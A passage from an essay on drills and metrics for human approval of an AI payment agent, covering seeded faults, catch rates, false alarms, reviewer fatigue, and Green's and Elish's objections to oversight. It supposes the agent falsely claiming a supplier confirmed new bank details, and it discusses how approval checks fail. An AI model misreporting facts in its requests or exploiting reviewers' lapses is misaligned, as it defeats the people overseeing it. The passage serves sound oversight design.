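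Choosing how often to plant faults is harder. Hunter and colleagues suggest altering perhaps one in a thousand of the emails that an AI drafts for doctors. At that rate the foundation would plant one fault every eight months and learn almost nothing. Planting five a month would give it 20 in four months, but faults would then be unusually common, at about 4% of requests. People find more of what they expect to see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A drill will therefore probably overstate how well the finance director catches real faults.

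No drill should be able to move money. In Anthropic's test, only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. The foundation can similarly create the request only in the approval system, with no payment order behind it. As a second protection, the gateway should keep a list of seeded request numbers and reject those requests even if the finance director approves them. The auditor should try this with a $1 request before the first drill.

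Hunter and colleagues advise weighing realism against risk, and moving a drill to a separate training environment if nobody can be sure of stopping it in time. The foundation can run payment drills on the live system because the gateway can reject the payments. It should practise using the stop control on a copy of the system, since a false alarm about a thief could halt real trading during a market fall.

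After each drill, the auditor should tell the finance director which fake requests she missed and which she caught. If she isn't told about the ones she caught, she may call a supplier about an invoice that never existed. The auditor should then remove the fake requests from the agent's training data and from the fault rates in the audit report.

It is less clear that drills make people better at spotting faults. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results. Fake scam emails have been studied for longer, and some of the results are discouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that showing a training page to people who fell for a fake email did not make them more resistant, and may have made them less so. The foundation should use drills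 mainly to measure how well reviewers spot faults.

### Scoring misses and false alarms

Suppose the finance director catches 14 of the 20 seeded faults, or 70%. With so few faults, chance strongly affects the result. A 95% confidence interval, which shows the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 46% to 88%. If she had caught 70 out of 100, the interval would run from 60% to 79%.

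The trustees should therefore not read much into small changes. If she catches 17 of 20 next year, she may have improved or just been luckier. They should also decide in advance what result would lead them to act. If they want to be confident that she catches at least half of faults in general, 14 out of 20 is not quite enough.

The types of fault she missed may be more useful to know than the total. Suppose she caught all six duplicate invoices and six of the seven payments to former students, but only two of the seven changes to bank details. Even without a precise percentage, the foundation could respond by requiring someone to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before any new account goes on the approved list.

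A reviewer can catch every fault by refusing everything, so the auditor has to count false alarms too. The scalex.dev blog post *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on an online game in which people approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. Over about 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, which shows that a perfect catch rate can be misleading. The miss rate itself is weak evidence about real work, because this was a game and about a third of its commands were threats.

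Suppose the finance director catches 70% of faults and wrongly refuses 2% of sound requests, while her deputy catches 90% but wrongly refuses 30%. Over a year of 1,440 requests, 1% of them faulty, the deputy would let through about three fewer faults and raise about 400 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes 20 minutes to sort out at $80 an hour, the extra alarms cost about $10,600. The deputy's caution is therefore worth it only if the average missed fault costs more than about $3,700, which could be true of large payments to new accounts but not of $300 instalments.

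The auditor should check that a real request was sound before counting its refusal as a false alarm, because the finance director may have found a fault that nobody planted.

The foundation can test the auditor in much the same way. A second firm could place ten faults in a copy of the quarter's records before she draws her sample, then count how many of the faults in her sample she reports. The panel hears perhaps two cases a year, too few for a useful catch rate, so a practice hearing with one false document would be a better test.

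### Warning signs between drills

Between drills, the approval system's own records can show that a reviewer is in trouble. Each sign below also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Response if the problem is real |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | The requests need no judgement | Fewer but better cases |
| No refusals for months | The agent made few faults | Plant faults, then rotate reviewers if they go unnoticed |
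| Growing backlog | Illness or one busy week | Tighter limits on the agent's activity |
| The same type of fault missed repeatedly | The screen does not show the relevant fact | Less autonomy for that type of action |

If the finance director approves a $6,000 invoice in four seconds, she cannot have read it. Telling her to slow down would probably help for only about a week. It would be better for the gateway to approve invoices that exactly match a purchase order and are paid to a long-standing account, and to send her the rest with the documents attached. She would then get fewer requests, and a larger share of them would be worth her time.

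A short period without refusals means little. If 1% of requests are faulty and a reviewer catches 70% of the faults, she has about a 43% chance of refusing nothing in a month of 120 requests, but less than a 1% chance of refusing nothing in six months. If she has still refused nothing by then, either the agent is making fewer faults than expected or she is missing them, and planting a few faults in the requests would help to show which. If she is missing them, she and her deputy could swap roles every three months and compare notes.

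Because unanswered requests expire, a backlog at the foundation would show up as expired requests and late payments. Lowering the agent's daily trading limit would reduce the number of requests without removing any checks. Raising the approval threshold could also clear the queue, but it would remove checks when the reviewer is least able to cope. If a lower limit would delay urgent work, the foundation needs a second reviewer.

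When reviewers keep missing the same kind of fault, the agent should have less autonomy. If neither the finance director nor her deputy notices forged changes to bank details, the agent should no longer be able to propose changes to those details, and a member of staff should handle them from start to finish. The trustees can restore the permission if the reviewers do better in a later drill.

The finance director should not be judged on these signs alone. If she knows that fast approvals trigger an alert, she can leave a request open without reading it and approve it later.

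Responsibility for fixing the problem is also shared. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU law makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the organisation using the system controls many causes of that bias, such as motivation and working conditions. The foundation's agent falls outside that rule, but control is divided in a similar way. The investment firm designs the approval screen, and the foundation decides how many other jobs the finance director has.

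### Green's objection: oversight can excuse a flawed system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Such policies typically let governments use an algorithm in important decisions if a person oversees it. Green argues that the evidence shows people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. He thinks the requirement therefore gives officials and the public a false sense of security, and makes it easier to adopt systems that should have been rejected.

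Some evidence from courts supports him. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which showing people a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them.

The foundation could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent would make ten bad payments of $2,400 a year if nobody checked it, a loss of $24,000. The trustees accept this risk because the finance director approves payments and they assume she will catch 90% of the bad ones, leaving a loss of $2,400. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the loss is about $20,700, almost nine times what the trustees expect.

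Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is more mixed than this. In some studies, human operators caught a system's errors, and researchers have learned more about what helps them, such as training on realistic mistakes. The law students who used cited evidence are a newer example. On this view, when reviewers miss faults in an experiment, it may show that they lacked time or information, not that oversight is impossible.

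Another reply is to have more than one person oversee the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into three layers. In its example of a hiring system, one person can ignore the AI's view of a particular applicant, others watch the whole system and can switch off the faulty part, and a compliance team can also propose repairs. The foundation's approvals, audits and panel work in a similar way. But layers help less if they all rely on the same false report from the investment firm.

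Green would keep people involved, but he proposes that an organisation should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before it relies on either. This seems right, and it is practical for the foundation. The trustees could run a drill before they let the agent pay new accounts, and refuse permission if the results are poor. They should also ask whether they would accept the agent's losses if the finance director caught nothing. If not, they need a tighter hard limit.

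Green's standard would be too strict if it required proof for every small permission. With 20 faults, the foundation cannot measure the catch rate precisely, and a trial large enough to do so might cost more than the payments at risk. A low cap is a better safeguard than a long trial for payments of a few hundred dollars.

### Elish's objection: the human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot had switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots, who had little practice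 flying by hand at that altitude and only minutes to understand what was wrong.

Something similar could happen to the finance director on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent's request falsely states that a supplier has confirmed its new bank details, and she approves a forged $9,000 invoice. The investment firm points to her approval, which has her name and the exact time on it, but the record doesn't include the design of the screen that misled her.

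Sometimes the person does deserve part of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. As Hunter and colleagues recount, the software did not allow for pedestrians outside a crossing, and the police called the crash entirely avoidable had the driver paid more attention to the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber was also at fault, because it had earlier reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one, and attention fades during work as dull as watching a car that usually drives itself.

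Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and that several people can be responsible for the same harm. The finance director could have refused the forged invoice, so she had causal power. She lacked epistemic access if the only evidence on her screen was false. If the supplier's real phone number was also there and she ignored it, she shares the responsibility with the firm. Reed and colleagues draw on a similar legal principle, that it makes sense to hold someone accountable only if they had both knowledge and control.

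People seem to feel less involved in an outcome when their oversight role gives them no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. This is evidence about how overseers see their own part, not about whom others would blame.

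Sterz and colleagues accept that people pay more attention when they know they will have to explain a decision, but add that personal accountability can backfire. A reviewer who has to justify refusals but not approvals may approve something she doubts because that is easier to defend.

The foundation can keep the useful part of accountability by asking the finance director for a one-line reason for a random few of her approvals as well as her refusals. The approval system should save a copy of the screen as she saw it. The foundation's contract with the investment firm should state that her approval does not release the firm from liability for false information in the agent's request. The trustees should not discipline her for honest misses in a drill, because that would give her a reason to want the drills to stop.
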